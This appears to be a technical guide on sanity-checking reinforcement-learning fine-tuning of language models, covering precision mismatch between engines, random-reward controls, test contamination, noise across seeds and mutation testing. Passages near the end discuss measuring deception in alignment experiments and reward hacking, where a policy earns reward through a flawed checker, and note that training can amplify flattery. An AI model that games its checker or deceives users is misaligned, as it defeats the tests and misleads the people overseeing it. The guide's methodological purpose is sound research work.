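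He also runs supervised fine-tuning before any RL, to test the data and the training loop with little compute. In one such run, the loss fell smoothly from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps, and the share of correctly predicted tokens rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. Malformed data or a crash while saving would have shown up in this run. He adds that the model should write some answers on its own, because it can predict the next token of a given solution well and still generate nonsense.

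The number of steps depends on what the run is for. Fifty may be enough to show that the model learns, but some faults appear much later. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose until about step 300 and then collapsed, so a 200-step sanity run would have shown no sign of trouble. The model still collapsed, somewhat more slowly, with only a quarter of the problems. Researchers can therefore save money by using fewer problems, but a run with fewer steps may miss the collapse.

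The last choice is the expected result, which the researcher writes down before starting. For a run on grade-school mathematics it might read:

```
untrained model      82% on the test set, measured with the same script
step 50              at least 90%
step 150             level, between 92% and 96%
truncated rollouts   below 5% throughout
stop early if        no group has mixed rewards in the first 20 steps
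```

The numbers can come from someone else's run with the same model. Without them, almost any rising curve looks like success, even a climb from 82% to 86% when correct code reaches 94%. After the 156 steps of zero reward described earlier, Verma added the rule for stopping early.

### When the reward stays flat

Verma's first real task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The first version limited rollouts to 256 tokens. Every rollout hit the limit before the model had given its answer, so all of them failed and the advantages were zero. No change to the learning rate or the algorithm could have helped. By the third version, he had raised the limit to 1,024 tokens. About 3% of rollouts were then truncated, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of roughly 3.

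He now asks three questions about a flat reward before he changes the algorithm. These are the first three steps here, and the other two follow from the tests in earlier sections.

1. Do the rollouts finish, or do they hit the length limit?
2. Does the reward code find an answer in them? Scoring ten rollouts by hand settles this.
3. Do the rewards differ within groups? If not, the next thing to know is whether the groups are all wrong or all right.
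4. Is the gradient norm above zero, and do the new weights reach the sampling engine?
5. Is the learning rate far too low or too high? If it isn't, the algorithm itself comes under suspicion.

The first three steps need only stored rollouts and take minutes. It makes sense to answer them before paying for another run.

A working run can also look like a failed one in the log. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems, about 70% of the steps showed a reward and a loss of exactly zero. He was about to stop the run when he noticed that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48. In another run, on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 1.2% at the start to 5.0% after ten steps and 29.7% after twenty. A rule for stopping early should therefore depend on whether any groups are mixed, and should cover more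 than a handful of steps.

### A run that levelled off at 94–95%

Verma's reference run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on GSM8K, which has 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions. It used eight rollouts per prompt. He evaluated the trained and untrained models with the same script:

| Step | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% |
| 50 | 93.0% |
| 100 | 94.62% |
| 150 | 94.62% |
| 200 | 94.54% |
| 250 | 94.85% |

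On 1,319 questions, the standard error at this score is about 0.6 points. The highest and lowest scores from step 100 onwards differ by four questions, so the last 150 steps produced no measurable gain. Verma concludes that he should have stopped earlier.

He warns against confusing such a plateau with a run that has stopped learning because the rewards within each group are equal, and says that rewards within groups still vary at a healthy plateau. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a model that gets 95% of its answers right also produces mostly uniform groups. Even if every question were equally hard, only about a third of groups of eight would contain a mistake. Logging all-right and all-wrong groups separately is more useful, because a plateau with mostly all-right groups means the model has mastered the task, while one with mostly all-wrong groups means the task is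 too hard for it.

The gain of 13 points is far too large to be chance, so this setup can learn. But some of the early gain may come from the model learning to put its answer in a box rather than from better arithmetic. The task is also a fairly weak test because the model starts at 82%. A bug that slows learning or stops it at 92% would be easy to overlook, especially if nobody had predicted the ceiling.

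### Problems that the model can certainly solve

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a sanity test that keeps only problems the model sometimes solves. A good algorithm should eventually bring the model close to 100% accuracy on this training set. If accuracy stops well below that, the model's ability can't be the reason.

They built the test for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, as follows:

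1. Sample 40 responses to every problem in the MATH dataset.
2. Keep the problems on which the model is right between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 1,460.
3. Train on these problems and record the training accuracy.
4. Count the run as a pass if the accuracy settles above a high threshold, such as 95%.

Sampling forty responses per problem keeps out many problems that are too hard but would pass with a smaller sample. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 10%, the problem has a 4% chance of passing the filter, which requires at least 8 of 40 responses to be right. With 8 responses per problem, the requirement would be two right answers, and the chance would be 19%. The filter also makes most groups useful at the start of training, since even a problem with a 20% success rate gives mixed rewards in 83% of groups of eight.

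The test runs used eight GPUs, a context of 8,000 tokens, and batches of 64 problems with eight rollouts per problem. At that batch size, one pass through the dataset takes about 23 steps. Each batch contains different problems, so accuracy averaged over a whole pass is more reliable than accuracy from a single step.

Qi and colleagues compared several ways to handle training-inference mismatch. Most rely on *importance sampling*, which multiplies the gradient by the training engine's probability for the sampled text, divided by the sampling engine's. This weight can become very large, so some methods cap it for each token, and others drop a whole response if its weight exceeds a limit. They ran the main comparison in two libraries, verl and Oat. The first three rows used BF16, discussed earlier, and the last used FP16, another 16-bit format.

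| Method | Best training accuracy | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (the Dr. GRPO variant) | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | yes |
| GRPO with capped token weights | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | yes |
| GRPO, dropping responses with large weights | 95% | no, but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with importance sampling, in FP16 | 99% | no |

GSPO, the variant with one probability ratio per response, lasted longer and reached higher rewards than GRPO with capped token weights. But in verl, its gradient norm became NaN after 1,200 steps.

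The method in the third row only just reaches the threshold. It also scored lower than FP16 on AIME 2024, a competition the model hadn't trained on (34% against 39%).

Qi and colleagues write that passing "is not a guarantee of universal success", while a failure strongly suggests a badly designed algorithm. The reward code computes the training accuracy, so a policy could reach 99% by exploiting a faulty checker. It could also get there by memorizing 1,460 answers. A second checker and a held-out set help rule out both possibilities.

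### What a failed test has tested

Qi and colleagues consider an algorithm that fails this test unreliable or fundamentally flawed, but their results don't support such a clear verdict, because the software and numerical precision also affected performance. The same version of GRPO peaked 11 points higher in one library than in the other, which they attribute to the different software that splits the work between GPUs. They also had to fix a bug in verl's version of Dr. GRPO before they could test it. In FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared, so a researcher who had tested only in BF16 would have rejected GRPO for what was largely a problem of numerical precision.

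Training stability also depends on factors other than precision. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same problems, using GRPO in BF16 each time. They changed only whether each engine *compiled* the model, which means merging several operations into one GPU routine. Training was stable when both engines or neither compiled the model, but when only one did, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

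The pass mark therefore applies to a whole combination of algorithm, library, precision and engine settings. To learn which part is at fault, a team has to hold the others fixed. A team testing new code could start with an algorithm and a precision that have passed elsewhere, while one testing a new algorithm should first get a known algorithm to pass in the same code.

The threshold is also specific to the model whose responses were used to select the problems. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reuses the 1,460 problems for a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. Even the stable run levelled off at a training reward of about 0.93, so correct code might miss the 95% mark. The paper doesn't present that run as a pass or a failure, but anyone who reuses the dataset for another model should repeat the filtering.

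### Where the mismatch comes from

Most RL software generates rollouts with one program and computes the update with another, because each program is fast at only one of the two jobs. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign tokens slightly different probabilities, mostly because they round numbers at different points.

Suppose an intermediate result is 1.003, and the next operation subtracts 1 and multiplies by 100. A program that stores the intermediate result in BF16 rounds it to 1.0 and gets 0. A program that keeps it in float32 until the end gets 0.3. Compilation changes results in this way, since a merged routine has no need to store the intermediate value. The order in which a GPU adds numbers matters too, and it can depend on the batch size. (The lost weight updates described earlier are another effect of BF16, which *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*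 (2026) also treats as a hidden mismatch.)

The differences are usually small but occasionally change what the model would write. In an example from VeXact's developers, the sampling engine running Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the training engine's most likely token after "states" was a colon followed by a line break.

If the sampling and training engines compute different probabilities for the same tokens, the rollouts come from a slightly different policy than the update assumes. In many libraries, checking that the probability ratio in the objective starts at 1 doesn't detect this mismatch, because the library recomputes the stored probabilities with the training engine before the first update. The ratio therefore compares the training engine with itself and, as Ke and colleagues point out, starts at exactly 1 however much the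 sampling engine's probabilities differ.

### Measuring it before training

The measurement takes a few hundred responses and no training:

1. Load the same weights into both engines, with the precision, compilation settings and number of GPUs planned for the target run.
2. Sample responses at temperature 1 and without top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens. Either setting would otherwise change the sampling engine's probabilities for a legitimate reason.
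3. Store the token ids and the log-probabilities that the sampling engine recorded.
4. Give the same ids to the training engine. Converting the tokens to text and back can produce different tokens.
5. Subtract, for every token in the responses:

```
δₜ = log π_train(token t) − log π_sampler(token t)
```

It is worth reporting the average absolute value of δ, its largest absolute value, and its sum over each response. The plain average isn't enough because positive and negative errors cancel. The average absolute value can also be small when a few tokens have large errors. In one of VeXact's comparison runs, it was small in every batch, but the largest difference came close to 1, which means one engine gave a token nearly three times the probability the other did.

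Ke and colleagues instead estimated the KL divergence between the engines and found it was between 0.00038 and 0.00074 per token on three models in BF16. When δ is small, the divergence is about half the average of δ², so a typical δ on these models was 0.03 to 0.04. If a team finds an average of 0.5, rounding is an unlikely cause. The engines are more likely to have different weights, temperatures or prompts, which is easy to fix before the run.

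A small mismatch at the start does not guarantee stable training. Qwen3-8B-Base had the lowest divergence of the three, 0.00038, and still collapsed in BF16. Qwen3-1.7B trained stably with a divergence of 0.00072 after Ke and colleagues changed where part of the training code rounds numbers. Evidently no single value is safe, at least for this average.

The mismatch can also grow during training. Qi and colleagues saw it rise before every collapse, so the sanity run should log it at every step. The logged metric has to compare the training engine with the sampling engine. In one run with recomputed probabilities, VeXact's developers saw the reward fall from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps while the usual KL estimates stayed nearly flat. Those estimates compared the training engine's new policy with its old one.

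### Why eight tokens are too few

TRL's standard smoke test samples at most 8 tokens per rollout, while a reasoning model may write 8,000. Suppose the errors in log-probability are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01 per token. The standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the length:

```
    8 tokens    0.01 × √8     = 0.03    probability of the response off by about 3%
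8,000 tokens    0.01 × √8,000 = 0.9     off by a factor of about 2.4
```

The same fault is negligible in the smoke test but serious in the target run. Ke and colleagues' figure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model implies a typical error of 0.036, so the summed error at 8,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of 3.2, or a factor of about 25.

Real errors aren't independent. If every token's log-probability is off by 0.001 in the same direction, the total error grows in proportion to length and reaches 8 at 8,000 tokens. Rare large errors also matter. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the differences stay close to zero in an ordinary model but include many extreme values in a mixture-of-experts model, where the two engines sometimes send a token to different experts. Suppose one token in 10,000 has such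 an error. Three rollouts of 8 tokens would have about a 0.2% chance of containing one, while a hundred rollouts of 8,000 tokens would contain about 80.

Response length also affects the update itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a given mismatch per token, the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the length. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be smaller, but Qi and colleagues also measured the mismatch over whole responses in BF16 and found that it gets worse with length.

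If an alignment experiment compares two rewards and one leads the policy to write much longer chains of thought, that arm has more mismatch and may collapse for purely numerical reasons. Researchers might then attribute the strange behaviour to the reward. To guard against this, the sanity run should use the target's length limit, and the log should include the mismatch and response length for each arm.

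### Does FP16 solve it?

FP16 stores the fraction in 10 bits, compared with 7 in BF16, so its neighbouring values are eight times closer together. Qi and colleagues argue that this makes the engines' results differ much less. When they scored the same model's responses to competition problems in both engines, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. They also report steadier training in FP16 for a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model derived from Llama. On the 1,460 problems, training in BF16 was also stable when the sampling engine used 32-bit numbers, but sampling took almost three times as long.

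FP16 can't store numbers above about 65,000, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. To preserve those gradients, training software multiplies the loss by a large factor, then divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. PyTorch skips the update if a gradient overflows, so the weights may not change during an FP16 smoke test of only a few steps, even if the code is correct.

Later work by Dirhoussi and colleagues also found that FP16 made RL more stable, according to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. But when Zhang and colleagues tried FP16, their run collapsed much like the BF16 one. Lowering the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 did keep the mismatch small. If the mismatch were only a fixed amount of rounding noise, the learning rate shouldn't matter. They suspect that large, noisy updates move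 the weights to values where rounding errors have more effect.

A learning rate that low makes training slow, so they propose lowering it only when needed. Around step 100, long before the collapse, the average response in their runs suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more. They multiply the step at which this happens by 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, down to a tenth of its starting value. This prevented the collapse in BF16 and FP16. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family, so it may not carry over to others, but the jump in length is still easy to watch for.

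The two groups used different models, problems and algorithms, so it is hard to say why FP16 was enough in one case and not in the other. Zhang and colleagues used a larger training set and, unlike Qi and colleagues, did not filter it for problems of medium difficulty. FP16 is worth trying because it takes only a few lines of code, but a team should test it in a long sanity run before relying on it.

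Another approach is to make the two engines agree exactly. VeXact uses the same model code as the training engine, along with GPU routines that add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, so its probabilities match the training engine's to the last bit. VeXact's developers compared it with vLLM, a widely used sampling engine, on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With vLLM, the training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 after step 280, while with VeXact it kept rising, to 0.753. Because only the sampling engine differed, this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run.

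In the first ten steps of a GSM8K run, 17.3% of the tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to their advantage with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. The VeXact result is surprising because an update for one token usually disturbs others, but the comparison is easy to repeat on any small model.

A run may not need exact agreement between the engines. Ke and colleagues changed the training code to round in the same places as vLLM in the calculation that encodes each token's position. This reduced the divergence by only 3% to 22%, but it prevented the collapse in all four models they trained and slowed the training computation by at most about 2%. More precision doesn't always bring the engines closer. When they kept more digits in a different part of Qwen3-8B-Base, the divergence rose from 0.00038 to 0.00042. FP16 probably helps because it usually brings the engines closer together.

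Correcting the loss can also work. VeXact's developers found that capping the token weights and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch gave results close to those of their exact engine, but they needed that engine to check whether the limits were right. For mixture-of-experts models, *FP8-RL* (2026) describes recording which experts the sampling engine used and making the training engine use the same ones.

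Exact sampling is somewhat slower, but this matters less on a small model. If a sanity run collapses, a team can repeat it with an exact engine and change nothing else. If the second run is stable, the mismatch was the cause, and the team can look for a faster remedy. If it also collapses, the cause is something else, perhaps the learning rate or the reward.

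## Adding control runs that show whether the reward caused the result

Even in a stable sanity run, a rising score doesn't show that the reward caused the improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with rewards decided by coin flips, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points. When they rewarded right answers instead, it rose by 29.1. A team that had run only the second experiment would have credited the whole gain to rewarding right answers.

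To find out what the reward contributed, researchers need *control runs*, which are identical to the main run except for one factor.

### Six controls, cheapest first

1. **The untrained model.** This takes no training. The model gets the same prompt, decoding settings, length limit and answer extractor as the trained one.
2. **A constant reward.** This repeats the earlier test of the update, now on the real model. The score should stay where it was, and a few dozen steps are enough. When Shao and colleagues gave every rollout a reward of 0, their model didn't change.
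3. **A random reward.** Each rollout gets 1 or 0 by coin flip. This run has to be as long as the main one, because the effect can be slow. A smaller model in the same study improved only after 100 steps.
4. **A shuffled reward.** The reward code scores the rollouts as usual, then the program shuffles the scores within each group.
5. **A second model family.** This means repeating both the main run and its control, often with a new chat format.
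6. **Further seeds.** These multiply the cost of everything above.

Shuffled rewards match the main run more closely than coin flips do. If the policy solves 5% of the problems and each group has eight rollouts, about 34% of groups contain both a success and a failure under the real reward, and only those groups affect the update. With coin flips, 99% of groups are mixed, so roughly three times as many affect the update. Shuffling within groups keeps the number of mixed groups and the size of every advantage, and removes only the link between a response and its score. Shuffling across the whole batch would lose this benefit because it would give rewards to groups with no successes. The match is closest early in training, before the main run's policy solves more problems and the mix of groups changes.

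The reward's contribution is the difference between the main run and the control, not between the main run and the untrained model. For Shao and colleagues, this is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points. The estimate is rough because the two runs may have improved in partly different ways.

### Coin flips that raise a mathematics score

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The untrained model solved 49.4% of them.

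| Reward | A rollout earned 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | its answer matched the reference | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matched the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | it matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip said so | 21.4 |
| Format | it contained a non-empty box, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

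They then trained eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of these rewards, including the one for wrong answers. Models from the Llama family (Meta) and the OLMo family (the Allen Institute for AI) mostly stayed the same or got worse with the random, wrong-answer and format rewards. The two OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for right answers.

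Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. To test whether the code caused the gain, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model start every answer with a sentence saying that it would use Python, and its score rose by 15 points. The format reward also stopped helping once they withheld it from answers that contained Python.

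The same habit of writing code hurt other models. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate without it, and it lost 19.4 points when forced to start with Python. Almost all of its gain from training came from problems where it stopped writing code.

In alignment experiments, training could strengthen a habit other than using code. For example, if a model already flatters the user in most of its answers, training might increase the flattery whatever the reward is. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as diagnostic controls in future work.

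### Does the clip amplify old habits?

A random reward contains no information about the responses, so it is odd that training on it strengthens one particular habit. On average, each response's advantage is zero. Most of the rewarded answers may be right, but that doesn't explain the effect, because most of the penalized answers would then be right too.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one rises above 1.2, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still lowers the probability. Below 0.8, only a positive advantage has an effect, and it raises the probability. With random rewards, clipping therefore moves the ratio back into the range between 0.8 and 1.2.

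For likely tokens, however, the upper clipping limit can be out of reach. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its ratio would reach 1.2 only at a probability of 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only push this token's probability up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can leave its band of 0.4 to 0.6 on either side. Over many updates, tokens the model was already nearly certain to write become even more likely.

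If this is right, the gain should disappear without the clip. Shao and colleagues removed the clip in three ways. Two of these made only one update per batch, which kept the ratio at 1. None of the three produced reliable improvement in 650 steps, though some seeds did well by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare algorithms on the same kind of model. The score stayed flat with two algorithms that don't use clipping, one of which uses the leave-one-out baseline described earlier. GRPO raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another. They also built a toy problem with two equally good choices, where GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start. That problem needs no language model, so any team can add it to its tests.

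Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They copied the settings of Shao and colleagues and found that the clip affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. In their runs, the score often rose without the clip and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to the clip. But this calculation compares average sizes and ignores direction, which weakens it. Under random rewards, the ordinary part points a different way at each update and largely cancels out, while even a small bias from the clip adds up.

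The paper's explanation is that random rewards harm a strong model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. For a group of 16 rollouts with 12 correct, the paper calculates a useful signal of 12 × 4/16 = 3 units and an expected loss from random rewards of 3 units, so the two cancel on average. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but it hardly explains why they improve.

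The two groups ran nearly the same experiment and got opposite results for the clip. Both also found large differences between seeds, so a few runs from each group may not be enough to resolve the disagreement.

### Or has the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue the text. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6% from the partial text alone. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test set published in 2025, after the Qwen models were released, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

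To get problems that no model could have seen, they wrote a generator for arithmetic expressions with random numbers, called RandomCalculation. The answers have many decimals, so a right-or-wrong mark would almost always be 0. They used a graded reward instead:

```
reward = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)
```

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct answer. The original also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 10 and the model's answer is 10.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.725.

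They trained on 700 of these problems and tested on 300 others. The correct reward improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and a reversed reward quickly ruined it. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and looks for the mechanism inside the model.

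The two explanations, memorization and clipping, are more compatible than the dispute suggests. If a model has memorized an answer, it gives that answer's tokens a high probability, and clipping favours high-probability tokens. Wu and colleagues make this argument themselves. Results from Shao and colleagues are also consistent with it. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

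Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, but did not improve a smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model. However, they also report that the Llama model's base model and teacher showed contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memorization.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence against a pure memory account in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training, and newly generated word problems that could not have leaked into that training. Some late copies improved a great deal with random rewards. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve the problem and write the answer in a set format. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real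 problems. When they removed the instruction as well, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that training can bring out existing ability without feedback on correctness. Some of the gain may just come from the model learning the answer format, which the instruction also specifies.

The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Under every explanation, the practical advice is to use a test set that is newer than the model, or generate one, and to include a run with a random or shuffled reward.

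### A baseline measured too low

Part of the apparent gain may also come from underestimating the untrained model's score. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the score given for the untrained model was well below the one reported by its developers or a standardized evaluation. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. The likely causes are the prompt format, the answer parser, the sampling temperature and the length limit. Training can then raise the score by teaching the model to cope with a flawed evaluation.

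Figures from Shao and colleagues' own project make the point for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| Model and prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4% |
| Untrained, told to start with Python | 64.4% |
| Untrained, an irrelevant prompt | about 69% |
| Trained with random rewards, default prompt | about 71% |

The third row comes from *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which reports that a prompt unrelated to the task scored 19.4 points higher than the default prompt. Changing the prompt therefore improves the score nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues similarly found that Qwen's base models score much better without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only brings the model back to that level.

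Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers from different evaluations but did not run the trained models through the better evaluation, which might have raised their scores too. The only way to find out is to score the trained and untrained models with the same script under several prompts. Researchers should choose the prompt on separate problems, because picking the best of ten prompts on the test set inflates the untrained model's score.

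Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026. They kept the figure of 21.4 points, but in the new abstract they name the clip as the exact mechanism, which the first version's abstract had left to future work. They also add there that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The revision isn't a direct reply to the critics, but it concedes much of what they wanted.

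### How much of the difference is noise?

Even with a fair baseline, a small test gives an imprecise score. If the model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is

```
√( p(1 − p) / n )

70% on 500 problems:   √(0.21 / 500) = 0.020, or 2 points
30% on  30 problems:   √(0.21 / 30)  = 0.084, or 8 points
```

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Shao and colleagues report that random rewards raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, or about three problems. Sampling several answers per problem makes the score steadier, but the score still depends partly on which 30 problems happened to be on the test.

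When both models answer the same problems, it is better to count the answers that change between right and wrong. Suppose that, on 500 problems, training turns 60 wrong answers right and 40 right answers wrong. The gain is 20/500, or 4 points, and its standard error is about √(60 + 40)/500, or 2 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of nearly 3 points.

A larger test doesn't help with the other source of noise, which is the training run itself. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, repeated one small run five times with a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The final scores differed by about 10 points. A spread of 10 points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of a little over 4, which gives the following standard errors for the difference between two arms:

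| Runs per arm | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points |
| 3 | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 2.5 points |

With a setup like this one, a team would need about six runs per arm for a 5-point difference to be meaningful. The setup was extreme (one training problem, one rollout per step), and ordinary runs probably vary less, but few teams measure that variation. The small model is the best place to measure it, since six sanity runs may use less compute than one target run.

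Random rewards give especially erratic results. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a copy of OLMo 16 times on the same stored rollouts, with different coin-flip rewards each time. The model started at 13.5%, and the best run ended at 80%. The average gain was only 4.5 points, and the best run accounts for more than 4 of them. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. A team that had done only one control run would most likely have seen almost no gain and concluded that random rewards have no effect on this model. With a different set of rollouts, the average gain was 13.7 points and was spread over more of the runs.

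Figures that report the best of several runs need careful reading. Mao and colleagues define their measure of a model's potential as an average over training randomness, but many of their most striking numbers are the best of 16 or 32 runs. Researchers should compare control runs and main runs by their averages across seeds, and show the result for every seed.

### When the unwanted behaviour doesn't appear

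The controls so far guard against false positives. Suppose a team reports that a reward for user approval raised the rate of deceptive answers from 2% to 9%. If a shuffled reward raises it to 8%, most of the increase comes from running RL on this model rather than from rewarding approval.

A null result needs a different control. If the deception rate stays at 2%, the reward may not encourage deception. But the model may also be incapable of it or never have produced it during training, or the detector may have missed it. A *positive control* is a run in which the researcher makes the behaviour easy and checks that it appears. For instance, the researcher could reward false statements directly, or first train the model on a few hundred deceptive examples.

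RL can only reinforce what the policy samples. A sanity run of 200 steps with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt produces 102,400 rollouts. If the untrained model would deceive in one response out of a million, the chance of at least one deceptive rollout in the run is about 10%, so a null result would not show whether the reward encourages deception. At one in 10,000, the run would produce about ten deceptive rollouts, which may or may not be enough for learning.

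A control run that directly rewards lying shows that the code can train the behaviour and that the detector can detect it, but not that the experiment would have picked up a weaker pressure. To test that, a team could start several runs from models that already deceive in 0.1%, 1% and 5% of responses, train each with the reward under study, and report the lowest starting rate from which deception increased. If deception doesn't increase in any run, the null result is far more convincing.

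The detector also needs to be tested. If it finds no deception in 300 test responses, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but only if the detector misses nothing. If it catches only one deceptive response in five, the upper limit is 5%.

Alignment studies that train with RL and report a positive control are hard to find, so the clearest examples come from mathematics. Wu and colleagues used the correct reward on RandomCalculation as a positive control. The model could learn those problems with the correct reward, so its failure to learn from random rewards was informative. The OLMo results of Shao and colleagues are informative for the same reason. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, early copies of OLMo gained almost nothing from either random or correct rewards, so their failure to learn from random rewards is much less informative. The starting score can't replace the control,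 since two copies that both began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the correct reward.

The closest evidence on unwanted behaviour concerns *reward hacking*, where a policy earns reward through a flaw in the checker. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A team that tested only Llama might have concluded that its reward was safe. The review also notes that a policy too weak to produce an exploit can't learn to use it, so tests on small models will tend to make a flawed reward look safe.

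### Planting bugs to test the tests

The tests themselves also need a positive control, because a test suite can pass even if it can't detect any bugs. Software engineers check for this with *mutation testing*, in which they insert a known bug, called a mutant, and see whether any test fails. If none fails, the suite has a gap.

Four of the faults from earlier sections make useful mutants for RL code. Going by how the tests work, the results on a single process should be:

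| Planted bug | Every parameter changes | Even-token task | Gradient over all 16 groups | Responses with known scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages multiplied by −1 | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| New weights never reach the sampler | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| Extractor accepts any number in the text | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Each process subtracts its own mean reward | missed | missed | missed | missed |

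The last bug has no effect unless a group is split between two processes, so only comparing a one-process run with a two-process run can catch it. Planting all four bugs takes an afternoon, and the interesting results are those that differ from the predictions. For example, if the code with reversed advantages passes the even-token task, the task is probably calling different code from the real run.

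Some mutants survive because they barely affect training. Doubling the loss changes little with Adam, which adjusts for the size of the gradient, so a training run is unlikely to detect it. The gradient test would detect it, but whether the doubling matters depends on the rest of the setup. For instance, a KL penalty added outside the doubled part would be only half as strong relative to the reward.

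Randomness complicates mutation testing in RL. A training run can fail on correct code and pass on faulty code, so a mutant counts as caught only if the test fails clearly more often with it than without it. Gou and Lu's experiment, described at the beginning, was in effect large-scale mutation testing, and the final score did not reveal most of the faults that affected only some of the values. Few similar measurements exist for language-model training. Until there are more, the final score is a poor choice as the only test, and exact comparisons on small inputs should come first.

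Shuffling the rewards is also effectively a planted bug, since it deliberately breaks the link between responses and scores. If an experiment's main result still appears with shuffled rewards, researchers can't use that result to distinguish a working reward from a broken one.

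## What a pass does not show, and what to check again at scale

Even if the code passes every test so far and every planted bug sets off the test that should catch it, the target run still differs from the small ones in several ways, each of which can expose its own faults. It uses more GPUs and memory, trains a larger and more capable model, generates longer responses, and lasts for days. Most of these faults can be found without the full run, because even a tiny model can run on a hundred GPUs or write 8,000 tokens.

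### Faults between GPUs and in memory

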